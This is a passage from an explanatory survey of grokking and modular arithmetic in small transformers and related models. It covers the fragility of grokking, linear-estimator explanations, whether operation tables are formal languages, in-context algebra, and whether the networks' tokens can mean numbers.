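Many studies of grokking analyse only a few runs. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, instead measured how often a very small transformer generalises. It has 11,856 adjustable weights and had some earlier training on web text. Ootani trained it on arithmetic with moduli up to 10 and counted a run as successful if held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. For addition modulo 10, with 80% of the table in the training set, the success rate depended strongly on weight decay:

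| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20% | 27% | 90% | 0% |

Too much weight decay thus prevented the network from learning the task at all. The amount of data also mattered. For ab + cd modulo 10, none of ten runs succeeded when the training set covered about 8% of the possible inputs, but all five runs at 40% did. Someone who had tried only the smaller training set might have wrongly concluded that the network was too small to learn the task.

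Ootani then changed only how the computer carried out the calculations. Using four processor threads instead of one changes the order in which numbers are added, and so changes the rounding errors. In 300 pairs of runs with the same starting weights, training data and order of examples, changing the number of threads reversed the outcome in 49 pairs. In one pair, held-out accuracy rose from 25% to 100%, and in another it fell from 80% to zero. But the number of successful runs hardly changed, with 74 on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor reversed 19 of 100 outcomes and again left the total almost unchanged.

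A single run is therefore poor evidence that a setting causes or prevents grokking. It is unclear how far these results apply to larger networks. The addition table modulo 10 has only 100 entries, so at most 20 pairs were left for testing. The delay was also short, with training accuracy only slightly ahead of held-out accuracy during the transition. And the network didn't place the digits on clean circles, so it may not have learned the method that Nanda and colleagues described. In their larger network, all five runs of the main experiment generalised.

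### A late jump without a new rule

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced the same pattern of early training accuracy and late test accuracy in a model too simple to switch methods. The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. It is trained to match the outputs of a "teacher" of the same form with fixed weights. The inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, with no tokens or tables.

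The test loss is the squared length of D, the difference between the model's weights and the teacher's. The training loss weights each direction of D by how much the training inputs happen to vary along it. An error in a direction with little variation hardly affects the training loss but counts fully in the test loss. Training also corrects such errors slowly, so the test loss falls later than the training loss.

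Both losses fall smoothly. The jump comes from the definition of accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. For a loss L, this gives

accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L)),

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. When the loss is 100 times the threshold, accuracy is 8%. When it has fallen to a quarter of the threshold, accuracy is 95%. The training loss reaches that level first, and the test loss gets there later.

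The size of the delay depends mainly on λ, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For λ below 1, the test loss late in training is about 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss. With ten examples per dimension the factor is about 2, but at λ = 0.9 it is about 380. For a very small threshold and a learning rate η, Levi and colleagues derive a delay of about

ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

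steps. With η = 0.01, that is about 40 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 56,000 for λ = 0.9. A scarcity of training data can thus produce a very long delay without any change in how the model works. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their model is an artefact of the accuracy measure and involves no transition from memorisation to understanding. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in linear models, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that does not use a neural network.

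The linear model's weights approach the teacher's steadily, with no special change when its test accuracy jumps, and it eventually learns the correct function. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore not evidence that a network has discovered a rule. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the test loss stays high for thousands of epochs and then drops, which the linear model cannot explain. Even so, the evidence that this network has replaced stored answers with a general method comes from the waves in its weights and the effects of deleting them. That evidence would be just as good if the network had generalised immediately.

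## Is an operation table a language?

Researchers describe these networks in terms taken from language models, saying that the input consists of tokens and that the network predicts the next one. Whether an operation table is a language depends on the definition, and the mathematical definition is very broad.

In computer science, a formal language is any set of strings over a fixed vocabulary. There are 113³ = 1,442,897 strings of the form "a b = c" in which a, b and c are residues modulo 113. Under addition, 12,769 of them are true, one for each pair of a and b. These true strings are a formal language, which includes "50 80 = 17" but not "50 80 = 18". In the standard experiment, the network trains on about 30% of this language and then has to complete the remaining strings.

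### Counting the states of an automaton

One measure of a formal language's complexity is the size of the smallest machine that recognises it. A finite automaton reads a string token by token and stores only its current state, which is one of a finite number. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Two beginnings of a string need different states if some ending makes one true and the other false. "50" and "51" need different states because the ending "80 = 17" fits only the first. "50 80" and "60 70" can share a state because both sums are 17, so the same endings fit both.

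| Tokens read so far | States needed | What the state has to record |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | nothing |
| a | 113 | the first number |
| a b | 113 | the sum |
| a b = | 113 | the sum, and that "=" has passed |
| a b = c | 1 | that the string is complete and true |

The total is 341, plus one reject state for every other string.

In a table of the same size filled with random results, almost certainly all the rows differ and every possible result appears somewhere. If both are true, the same count again gives 341 states, the most that any table with 113 symbols can need. The automaton has 12,769 transitions from the second row of states to the third, one for each pair of numbers, which together form a lookup table. The number of states doesn't reflect whether these transitions follow a pattern.

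Rules and random tables differ in the length of their shortest description. A single line specifies addition modulo 113, while a random table of the same size takes about 87,000 bits, or 6.8 for each entry. But a formal language can be any set of strings, however long its shortest description is. A network that has learned a formal language may therefore have learned a rule or stored a list.

For the same reason, calling a language regular means little. The regular languages are the simplest class in Noam Chomsky's hierarchy of grammars. They are the languages that a finite automaton can recognise, and they include every finite set of strings.

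### The case for calling it a language

The two sides do not seem to have debated each other in print in these terms. The cases for and against draw on separate works, and some steps in the arguments are reconstructions.

The case for calling an operation table a language begins with the task Power and colleagues set. Their model was a standard decoder-only transformer, the design that also generates text, and it could learn about its symbols only from their use. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) apply the word "language" to similar data, sequences in which each number is a fixed multiple of the last plus a constant, modulo m. They note that such a generator can count as a regular language, and that formal languages are useful for studying networks under controlled conditions.

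*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can learn to predict real text without any fixed knowledge of its symbols. This bears on an obvious objection to calling an operation table a language, which is that the network has no information about what its symbols refer to. A lexinvariant model gives a text the same probability after any consistent relabelling of its symbols, so "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are equally likely. In the paper, each character was given a new random vector in every passage, so the model could use only the pattern of repetitions within the passage. After 511 characters its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between, was 3.38, against 2.00 for an ordinary model.

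The step from there to operation tables is a reconstruction. If Huang and colleagues' system is a language model, then lacking information about what the symbols refer to can't disqualify a network trained on a table. Such a network has a vocabulary, distinguishes true strings from false ones, and correctly completes sentences that weren't in its training data. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Huang and colleagues' model infers each character's role from a long passage, while a three-token input contains no information about the role of any of its tokens. The table network therefore has to store all its information about a symbol in its weights.

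### The case for calling it only a mapping

The case against calling an operation table a language starts with the fact that the network predicts only a small part of each string. Power and colleagues calculated the loss on the answer alone. Nanda and colleagues' network has a logit for each of the 113 residues but none for the equals sign, so it could not output a complete equation. Training it to predict the other tokens would add little, because every pair of numbers is equally likely and the equals sign always comes third. That leaves the network only a function from two symbols to one to learn.

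The strings also have a fixed length and no recursion, because each position in "a b = c" holds exactly one token. But in ordinary arithmetic notation an expression can be part of a larger one, as in (a + b) + c, and sentences in human languages can contain other sentences.

*Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (Grigsby, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes its work from the earlier experiments, which all used a fixed operation on a finite group. It uses an infinite group, the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. Three reflections generate the group, so every symmetry can be written as a word in three letters, and many words give the same symmetry. A one-layer transformer had to find every letter that can begin a shortest word for a given symmetry. Accuracy was nearly 100% up to length 36 when the input was always the alphabetically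 first of the shortest words, but it began to fall at length 5 when the input was a random word.

This is closer to a language in the usual sense, but the success at length 36 is less impressive than it sounds, because the network didn't need to process long words. After looking at where the model directed its attention, Grigsby and colleagues proved that the first six letters of such a word always determine the answer. In one run, the model trained on all 63 words of up to six letters, then got all 7,335 unseen beginnings of words right. Those 63 words include 18 with six letters, which cover every six-letter opening a longer word could have.

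Chains of operations test the effect of length more directly. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) reports on transformers trained on chains of six steps and tested on chains of twelve. Each step combines the previous result with a new group element. The longer chains were hard for both types of model, especially when the group was the symmetries of a triangle.

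An automaton, by contrast, can check sums of any number of terms modulo 113. It needs only 228 states, fewer than for sums of exactly two terms, because it can keep a running total without counting the terms. It also needs 228 for a random table applied from left to right. In a group, the placement of brackets also makes no difference, so a network can combine neighbouring elements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight elements take three rounds. The two-term table covers only one of these combinations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) links this pairwise procedure to a proof by Liu and colleagues that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length.

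The last step is inferred from results on other architectures. Gromov's network without attention and Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine receive no sequence of tokens, yet they also solve modular addition with waves, so the sentence format doesn't help explain the solution. This is a good argument against drawing conclusions about language from the waves, but the true strings are still a formal language by definition, whichever machine completes them.

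### Symbols that change their role

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that falls between the two cases. Each training sequence consists of 200 facts such as "ab=c", separated by commas. There are 16 letters, and each sequence assigns them to group elements at random. In the paper's example, "g" might be the identity in one sequence and a 90-degree rotation in another. The groups, which have three to ten elements, are addition modulo 3 to 10 and the symmetries of the equilateral triangle, the square and the regular pentagon. One sequence can mix facts from several groups, each with its own letters.

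The transformer has four layers with eight attention heads each, and learns to predict every token, including the commas. Its accuracy rises with the number of facts it has seen in the sequence. With enough facts, accuracy is close to perfect, even when neither the final fact nor its mirror image ("ba" for "ab") appears earlier. Training included only two of the five groups with eight elements, but accuracy on the three unseen groups was also close to perfect.

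The model transferred well to semigroups, which are associative but need not have an identity or inverses. It did worse on quasigroups, which need not be associative but whose tables never repeat a symbol in a row or column. Its accuracy collapsed on magmas, which have no required properties. This is hardly a flaw in the model, because the missing entries of an arbitrary table don't follow from the others.

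Todd and colleagues proposed five strategies and built test sequences for each. The sequences included the facts the strategy needs and, unless the strategy was copying, left out copies of the answer. For example, suppose the letters d, a, e, b and c stand for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in addition modulo 5. The query "ac=" then means 1 + 4, which is 0 modulo 5, so the answer is d.

| Strategy | Facts that are enough | Accuracy, 50 facts | Accuracy, 100 facts |
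|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | ac=d | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | ca=d | 98% | 99% |
| Identity (for the query "ad=") | bd=b, so d changes nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Cancellation | aa=e, ab=c, ad=a and cc=b rule out every letter but d | 97% | 92% |
| Associativity | ab=c, aa=e and eb=d, so a(ab) = (aa)b = d | 60% | 57% |

Accuracy for cancellation and associativity was slightly lower with 100 facts than with 50, although extra facts should make a query easier. One possible reason is that queries that can't be solved by copying are rare late in a training sequence. Copying solves about 45% of queries at 50 facts and 90% at 200.

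Todd and colleagues also calculated how many ordinary queries the strategies could solve in principle. For queries with no answer to copy, averaged over sequences of different lengths, identity could solve 28.7%, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%. The total is 84.7%, close to the model's accuracy of 87.3%, but the model often fails when it needs associativity. If it solves only 60% of those cases, the strategies account for about 78%, and the gap grows from under 3 points to about 9. Lucky guesses may explain some of the gap, since partial elimination often leaves only two or three candidates.

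Interventions support four of the strategies. A single attention head does most of the copying. When Todd and colleagues transplanted its activity from a sequence with a copyable answer into one without, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. The head copies answers whether or not they are correct. In the symmetries of a polygon, ab and ba can differ, but the head still promotes the answer to "ba" when the query is "ab". It also promotes a false answer if the researchers insert a false fact.

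For identity queries, one head raises the logits of both letters in the query and another lowers the logit of the identity, which leaves the right answer. Cancellation is similar in that the model promotes all letters that belong to the same group and suppresses those that the facts rule out. Todd and colleagues found a small set of directions that carries the list of group members. When they replaced the activity along those directions with that from another sequence, the answer changed as predicted in 99.8% of cases.

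The skills appear in much the same order in every training run. The model first learns where the equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong together, then copying. Identity and cancellation then improve together, and associativity comes last.

### Why circles in one case and relations in the other?

Todd and colleagues found no circles like those Nanda and colleagues described. They attribute the difference to the tokens. In the fixed table, every training equation with 50 as an input adjusts the same embedding, so that embedding can come to encode an angle. But if "g" is the identity in one sequence and a rotation in the next, an angle that helps with the first will hurt in the second. Over many sequences, letters therefore have no consistent role that would be useful to encode in their embeddings.

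Under Huang and colleagues' definition, the best possible predictor for the in-context sequences is lexinvariant, because relabelling the letters of a sequence gives another that is just as likely. The fixed table lacks this symmetry. Swapping the names 17 and 18 throughout turns "50 80 = 17" into "50 80 = 18", which is false, so the network must treat the two tokens differently.

But a lexinvariant network could still use circles by identifying the group from the facts, assigning each letter an angle for that sequence only, and adding the angles. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, suggest why it might not. They studied how people and networks infer that A ranks above C from the facts that A ranks above B and B above C. A geometric strategy stores the items in order during training and then compares their positions. An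 algebraic strategy works through the given relations one at a time. Russin and colleagues accept that a network could build an ordering on the spot, but argue that working through the relations is less demanding.

The two strategies should produce opposite patterns of error, because stored positions are easier to distinguish when they are further apart, while a longer chain of steps leaves more room for mistakes. In transformers and in 40 human participants, accuracy rose with the distance between familiar items and fell with the distance between new items whose relations were in view. The parallel with groups is only suggestive, because rankings are simpler than groups and Russin and colleagues had trained their transformers to write out intermediate steps, so the algebraic strategy was partly built in.

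Tao and colleagues' network also has to infer something from context, the multiplier and the constant of a sequence, but each number keeps its own token. With the modulus 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one head learned to represent the numbers by their binary digits. In the test sequences the lowest digit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, and so on, so the model can look back 2, 4 or 8 steps and copy the digits that repeat. Its accuracy jumps at exactly those positions. A network can therefore learn numerical features even when it has to infer something from context, as long as its tokens have stable roles.

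The experiments also differ in table size, and nobody seems to have controlled for it. A group of ten elements has only 100 facts, and a sequence of 200 can include most of them, so a model can get many of the answers by copying and elimination. In the table modulo 113, elimination alone is not enough. Ootani's small transformer had fixed digit tokens and moduli up to 10, and it didn't form clean circles either. To isolate the effect of the tokens, researchers would have to train the same network on the same small groups, once with fixed letters and once with changing ones.

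### Which senses of "language" fit?

| Property | Fixed table | In-context algebra |
|---|---|---|
| The data are a set of strings over a vocabulary | yes | yes |
| The network learns to predict every token | no | yes |
| Symbols get their roles from the surrounding text | no | yes |
| An expression can contain another expression | no | no |

The fixed table is a language only in the first sense, which a random table also satisfies. Completing its unseen strings is still an achievement, whether or not we call them sentences. In-context algebra is more like ordinary text, where a reader can learn a new name or variable from its use, but its "facts" never become parts of longer ones. People also usually expect the sentences of a language to be about something, and none of the four properties requires that.

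## Do the model's symbols stand for numbers?

A person reads "50 80 = 17" as three numbers, but the network receives one-hot vectors, which carry no information about size. Becker-Kahn's *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’* therefore objects that the network is "not trained to 'act' on the numbers themselves". This casts doubt on whether the token researchers print as "50" has anything to do with the number fifty.

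The network might be able to recover from the equations what the one-hot vectors leave out. How much it could recover depends on how freely we can rename the residues without making any equation false.

### What the addition table leaves open

Multiply every residue modulo 7 by 3 and use the result as its new name:

| Old name | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

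The equation 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 5 = 6, which is also true. Each of the 49 equations becomes a true equation, because 3(a + b) = 3a + 3b. After the change, the table contains the same equations as before.

Mathematicians call such a relabelling an automorphism. If F(a) is the new name of a, then F(a ∘ b) = F(a) ∘ F(b) for every a and b. *Digital Finite Group Theory* (2026) writes the table for N elements as a single number in base N, with a ∘ b as the digit at position aN + b. The automorphisms are the minority of relabellings that leave this number unchanged.

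Modulo a prime p, multiplying by any number from 1 to p − 1 gives an automorphism of addition. There are no others, because the new name of 1 determines the rest. For example, 2 is 1 + 1, so its new name must be twice the new name of 1. Addition modulo 7 therefore has 6 automorphisms and addition modulo 113 has 112, counting the one that changes nothing.

Zero keeps its name in all 112 relabellings of the residues modulo 113, since it is the only residue that gives itself when added to itself. For any two non-zero residues, one of the relabellings turns the first into the second, so whatever the addition table implies about 1 it also implies about 50. The table doesn't determine which residue is 1, which residues are neighbours, or anything about order or size. Modulo 7, the sequence 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 fits the table as well as the usual counting order does.

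Training can't add information that the table lacks, because the random starting weights favour no token. Suppose someone takes Nanda and colleagues' trained network and gives each token x the weights that belonged to 3x. The altered network still gets every sum right, but its key frequencies are now 8, 10, 13, 42 and 43 instead of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Apart from rounding errors, training is as likely to produce the altered network as the original.

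This symmetry implies that every frequency should turn up equally often over many runs with a prime modulus. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports a similar result within a single network trained on addition modulo 15, whose 1,024 neurons were spread almost equally over the seven available frequencies. Relabelling can't fully explain this, because several residues share a point on the circle at some of these frequencies, while each residue has its own point at others, and no automorphism turns one kind of frequency into the other.

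### Adding the multiplication table

Suppose a network also had to learn multiplication modulo 7 with the same tokens. The relabelling by 3 would no longer work, because it turns 2 × 4 = 1 into 6 × 5 = 3, but 6 × 5 is 30, which leaves the remainder 2. In general, multiplying every name by u renames the product ab as uab, but the product of the new names is u²ab. These are equal for all a and b only if u is 1.

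| Tables the relabelling must preserve | Relabellings modulo 7 | Relabellings modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 112 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 48 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With both tables, every token has a unique description. The token for 1 is the only one besides zero that gives itself when multiplied by itself. The token for 2 is the sum of 1 and 1, the token for 3 is the sum of 2 and 1, and so on. A single operation can be enough. Furuta and colleagues included ab + b modulo 97 among their training tasks, and the only relabelling that preserves its table leaves every token unchanged.

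Even so, the residue 50 isn't the number fifty, because modulo 113 it is also the residue of 163 and of −63. Residues also can't be ordered by size in a way that fits with addition. If adding 1 always gave something larger, then 112 would be larger than 0, but 0 would also be larger than 112, because 112 + 1 = 0. A learner could work out from the two tables together which residue each token is, but not how many things are in a pile of fifty.

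### Can form alone give meaning?

There is a wider dispute about language models over whether having the right relations to other symbols is enough to give a symbol meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, and understanding as getting from an expression to its intent. A model trained only on form, such as marks on a page, is given expressions but never intents, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it receives.

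Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It becomes good at predicting their replies, but it has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out. When one speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only produce a reply that has followed similar messages before.

For the individual tokens of an addition table, relabelling makes this argument a proof. The token printed as "1" can be interpreted as the residue 1 modulo 113, but 111 other interpretations make the same equations true, and the training data give no reason to prefer any of the 112.

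The proof is harder to extend to whole expressions such as "50 80". In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model learns from a large collection of Java programs, without sample inputs or outputs, and then has to run one. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which this training leaves out. An operation table includes both inputs and outputs. "50 80" works like a very short program with the output 17, and the trained network produces correct outputs for expressions it has never seen. Bender and Koller allow that code with unit tests, which state what a program should return, gives partial access to meaning, but only to a learner whose developer has equipped it to interpret the tests. The network's only such equipment was a training objective that scores its answers.

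Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither refers to an object. They also understand "postage stamp", though a stamp could be made of glass or exist only online. Something is a stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery, which Piantadosi and Hill call its conceptual role. Similarly, a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. On this view, meaning in a system depends on how its internal states relate to each other, and can't be determined from its training data or architecture.

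Piantadosi and Hill wrote about large language models, but researchers know far more about the relevant internal relations in a modular addition network. Its vectors for 50 and 80 combine to give the direction for 17, just as 50 and 80 add up to 17 modulo 113. By this standard, the token "50" has only the role of a non-zero residue under addition, which it shares with 111 other tokens. A person also connects 1 with counting, multiplying and comparing quantities. Piantadosi and Hill can accept such a limited role as a partial meaning, since they hold that "water" already meant something before anyone knew water's chemical composition. On their view, a network with circles also differs importantly from a lookup table, whose stored answers need not be related to one another.

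One can accept part of this and still deny that the tokens refer to anything. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses "meaning" and "reference" so that every expression that refers has a meaning, but many meaningful expressions don't refer.

Others argue that a language model's words could refer to things because the people who wrote its training text used them that way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Mandelkern and Linzen's version of this argument. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. The argument gives little reason to think that the symbols of a network trained on an operation table refer to numbers, since a program generated the equations and nobody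 has used the tokens to talk about anything. The paper also reports a 2022 poll in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What a learner can get from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues put part of the dispute into mathematical terms. They grant that a system without access to the world can't identify the objects that words refer to, but ask whether it can learn which expressions have the same value.

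The learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle stands in for assertions in code, such as a line stating that x equals 3. The learner must use the answers to construct a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which can't consult the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions are equal in any context where both can occur.

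Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property they call strong transparency. The learner lists all strings in a fixed order. To represent an expression, it goes down the list until the oracle confirms that a string has the same value, and records that string's position. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they get the same position. If the list for addition modulo 7 starts with "0", "1", "2", then "5 + 4" gets the third position, the one for "2". If the list starts with "2", then "5 + 4" gets the first position. Both lists work equally well, so this kind of learning recovers values only up to a change of names.

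They also prove that it can be impossible when values depend on context. Their example is a family of small programming languages in which a constant M has an unknown value, possibly infinite. Each program prints whether a chosen number n is less than M. Suppose the learner has tried various numbers up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. M could still be 1,001 or infinite, which would give different answers for larger n. No finite number of questions can rule out every such case.

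An operation table is an extreme example of the possible case. Each equation is an assertion that two expressions, such as "50 80" and "17", have the same value, and that value never changes. With only 12,769 pairs and 113 single symbols, a learner could ask about all of them. But the theorem also holds for a table of random results, because the learner can ask any question. The network is trained on only 30% of the assertions and has to infer the rest, which it can do only because addition has a pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the network generalises.

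Todd and colleagues' in-context algebra task lacks strong transparency because each letter changes its value from one sequence to the next. Their transformer still learned the task. This is consistent with Merrill and colleagues' result, which shows only that some context-dependent languages are impossible for any learner.

### Experiments with logic and programs

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary language models achieve what the theorem permits. They invented a language of logical expressions built from T (true), F (false), AND, OR and NOT. They then trained models of about 87 million weights on strings of the form a = b, where a and b are different expressions with the same truth value. T and F never appeared alone on one side of an equals sign, so no training string directly stated an expression's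 value.

One model predicted each token from those before it, like GPT-2, and another filled in masked tokens, like RoBERTa. The researchers then trained probes to tell from the models' internal activity whether two unseen expressions had the same value. They also tested the models directly, without a probe, by checking whether they preferred the right truth value when completing a string. For comparison, they changed the language so that NOT could reverse the meaning of T or F elsewhere in the expression, which made values depend on context. Guessing would give 50% in every case:

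| Model and test | Fixed values | Context-dependent values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 type, probe with attention | 100% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 type, direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa type, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa type, probe with attention | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa type, direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Context-dependence did hurt the results, though the 82.5% is an average of five probes, one of which stayed near 50%. A failed probe also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned nothing. With fixed values, the simple probe found nothing in the RoBERTa-type model, yet the model completed over 95% of the strings correctly.

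Wu, Merrill and colleagues present the direct test as an answer to Bender and Koller, who had argued that even "Three plus five equals" was beyond any model trained purely on text. But success depended on how the training strings used the equals sign. Without strings of the form a = a, the simple probe of the GPT-2-type model did no better than chance. Adding them raised its accuracy to 92.7%, and adding b = a for every a = b raised it to 98.8%. The standard operation table has no strings of either form, so a network trained on it needs to learn only that the equals sign marks where the answer goes.

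The logical language can also be relabelled. Swapping T with F and AND with OR reverses the truth value of every expression, so any two that were equal remain equal. For example, "(T AND F) = (NOT T)" becomes "(F OR T) = (NOT F)", and both are correct. A model could therefore pass all the tests with fixed values even though no equation it had seen showed which symbol stands for truth. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) found that none of their models, trained on logic and on programming languages, definitively distinguished AND from OR. They used several kinds of training text, so this symmetry may not be the reason.

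Programs allow a more demanding test, because running one involves intermediate steps that the training text can leave out. Jin and Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024) used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five grids, each before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself, but never showed a grid partway through the run. A transformer with 350 million weights learned to write a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

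Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activity as it wrote, to read the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle after each step. A probe might succeed even if the model had kept only a record of the starting grids and the commands so far, because the probe itself could learn to work out where the robot was. To control for this, they changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings, and in another every command got a different meaning. They recalculated the robot's path under the new meanings and trained new probes to read it from the same model activity. If the model had stored only a record of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

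| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the original probes had not computed everything themselves. The differences are smallest for the two-layer network, which is the most powerful of the three probes and so can compute the most itself. For every probe, the difference is also smaller when left and right are swapped than when all the commands are changed. Jin and Rinard point out that, without obstacles, this swap only produces a mirror image of the robot's path.

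On an addition table, the same control would fail for any automorphism, which is a relabelling that preserves the table. For example, if the numbers lie on a circle under their usual names, they still lie on a circle after each name is multiplied by 3, but at a different frequency, so a probe for the new names would do just as well. The control could still rule out a relabelling that breaks the table, such as one that swaps 17 and 18 and leaves the rest alone. In Karel, the grids before and after each program tie "turn left" to a particular change of direction, but nothing in the addition table ties a particular symbol to the number 1 in this way.

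### Positions in a structure

Someone who knows that a table of unfamiliar symbols is addition modulo 113 would need only one hint to work out which number each symbol stands for. If they learn which symbol stands for 1, they can identify all the others by adding it repeatedly. The hint picks out one of 112 possibilities, so it carries less than 7 bits of information. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, similarly imagines a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. It is useless until someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, which makes the whole encyclopaedia readable.

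A philosopher might reject the complaint that the network never deals with the residues themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Paul Benacerraf observed in 1965 that mathematicians can build the natural numbers out of sets in many different ways, none of which is the right one. He concluded that numbers are not objects but "positions in structures", whose only important properties are their relations to one another. Stewart Shapiro later compared these positions to offices that different things can occupy. If that is correct, a residue modulo 113 is a place in the addition table, and the network's tokens occupy those places as well as anything could.

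Relabelling is also a problem for structuralists. If only relations matter, two objects with exactly the same relations should be one object. Yet i and −i are two numbers, even though swapping them leaves the structure of the complex numbers unchanged. The same is true of the 112 non-zero residues under addition. One response is to name one of the objects, as mathematicians do with i and as Armstrong's bilingual text would do. Another is to accept that the objects are distinct without further explanation, like the tokens in the network's vocabulary, which are separate from the start.

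Structuralism gives a different answer for the natural numbers, the ones people count with. They form an endless series with a first member, and the only relabelling that preserves this series is the one that changes nothing. A finite table that wraps around has a different structure, so a structuralist can say that the tokens occupy the places of residues, but not those of natural numbers. This does not settle whether the network represents residues, because the symbols in a printed addition table occupy the same places. Structuralism is a theory of what residues are, and it leaves open what a system has to do to represent them.

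If understanding a number means being able to use it, the network doesn't understand a number just because its token has the right place among the other tokens. A person who understands "eight" can count out eight plates and knows that eight is more than five. The network has never been given things to count, and no amount of further training on the table would teach it which of two tokens stands for the larger number.

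This is partly unfair, because residues don't count plates either. Adding 113 plates to a pile leaves its residue modulo 113 unchanged. But people do use residues for things that repeat, such as the days of the week. To use addition modulo 7 as a calendar, they have to choose which residue means "one day later", and any of the six non-zero residues fits the table. A network trained on that table adds correctly whichever they choose, but it has no information about which token means tomorrow and which means the day after.

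## Does the model learn general facts about the operation?

Someone who can add knows general rules as well as individual sums. They know that 50 + 80 equals 80 + 50 without working out either, and that adding zero to any number leaves it unchanged, even if they have never seen that number before. A complete addition table follows both rules, so any network that gets every entry right follows them too, and so does a lookup table. To test whether a network has learned a rule separately from the entries, researchers need cases where it still makes mistakes or where the elements are new to it.

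Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for such cases in transformers and MLPs. They hoped mathematicians could use small networks trained on one task to find structure that was not part of that task. They used 15 groups: modular addition with seven moduli from 64 to 512, the rearrangements of four, five and six objects, and the symmetries of five regular polygons with 30 to 240 sides.

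### Does the order matter?

The first test, symmetric consistency, measures how often the network gives the same answer, right or wrong, to mirrored pairs in the test set. A network that wrongly answers 71 to both 30 + 40 and 40 + 30 is still consistent on that pair. A network with perfect accuracy scores 100% whatever its method, so Kvinge and colleagues added a control, equal-value consistency. It measures how often the network gives the same answer to test pairs that need only have the same sum, such as 30 + 40 and 25 + 45.

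Kvinge and colleagues trained five transformers on 80% of the addition table modulo 100. In the first few epochs both measures were high, because the networks gave almost every pair the same answer. Both then fell, but symmetric consistency fell less and recovered sooner, and both ended near 100%. The networks' internal activity was more similar for mirrored pairs than for other pairs with the same sum. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the networks may have a separate mechanism for mirrored pairs.

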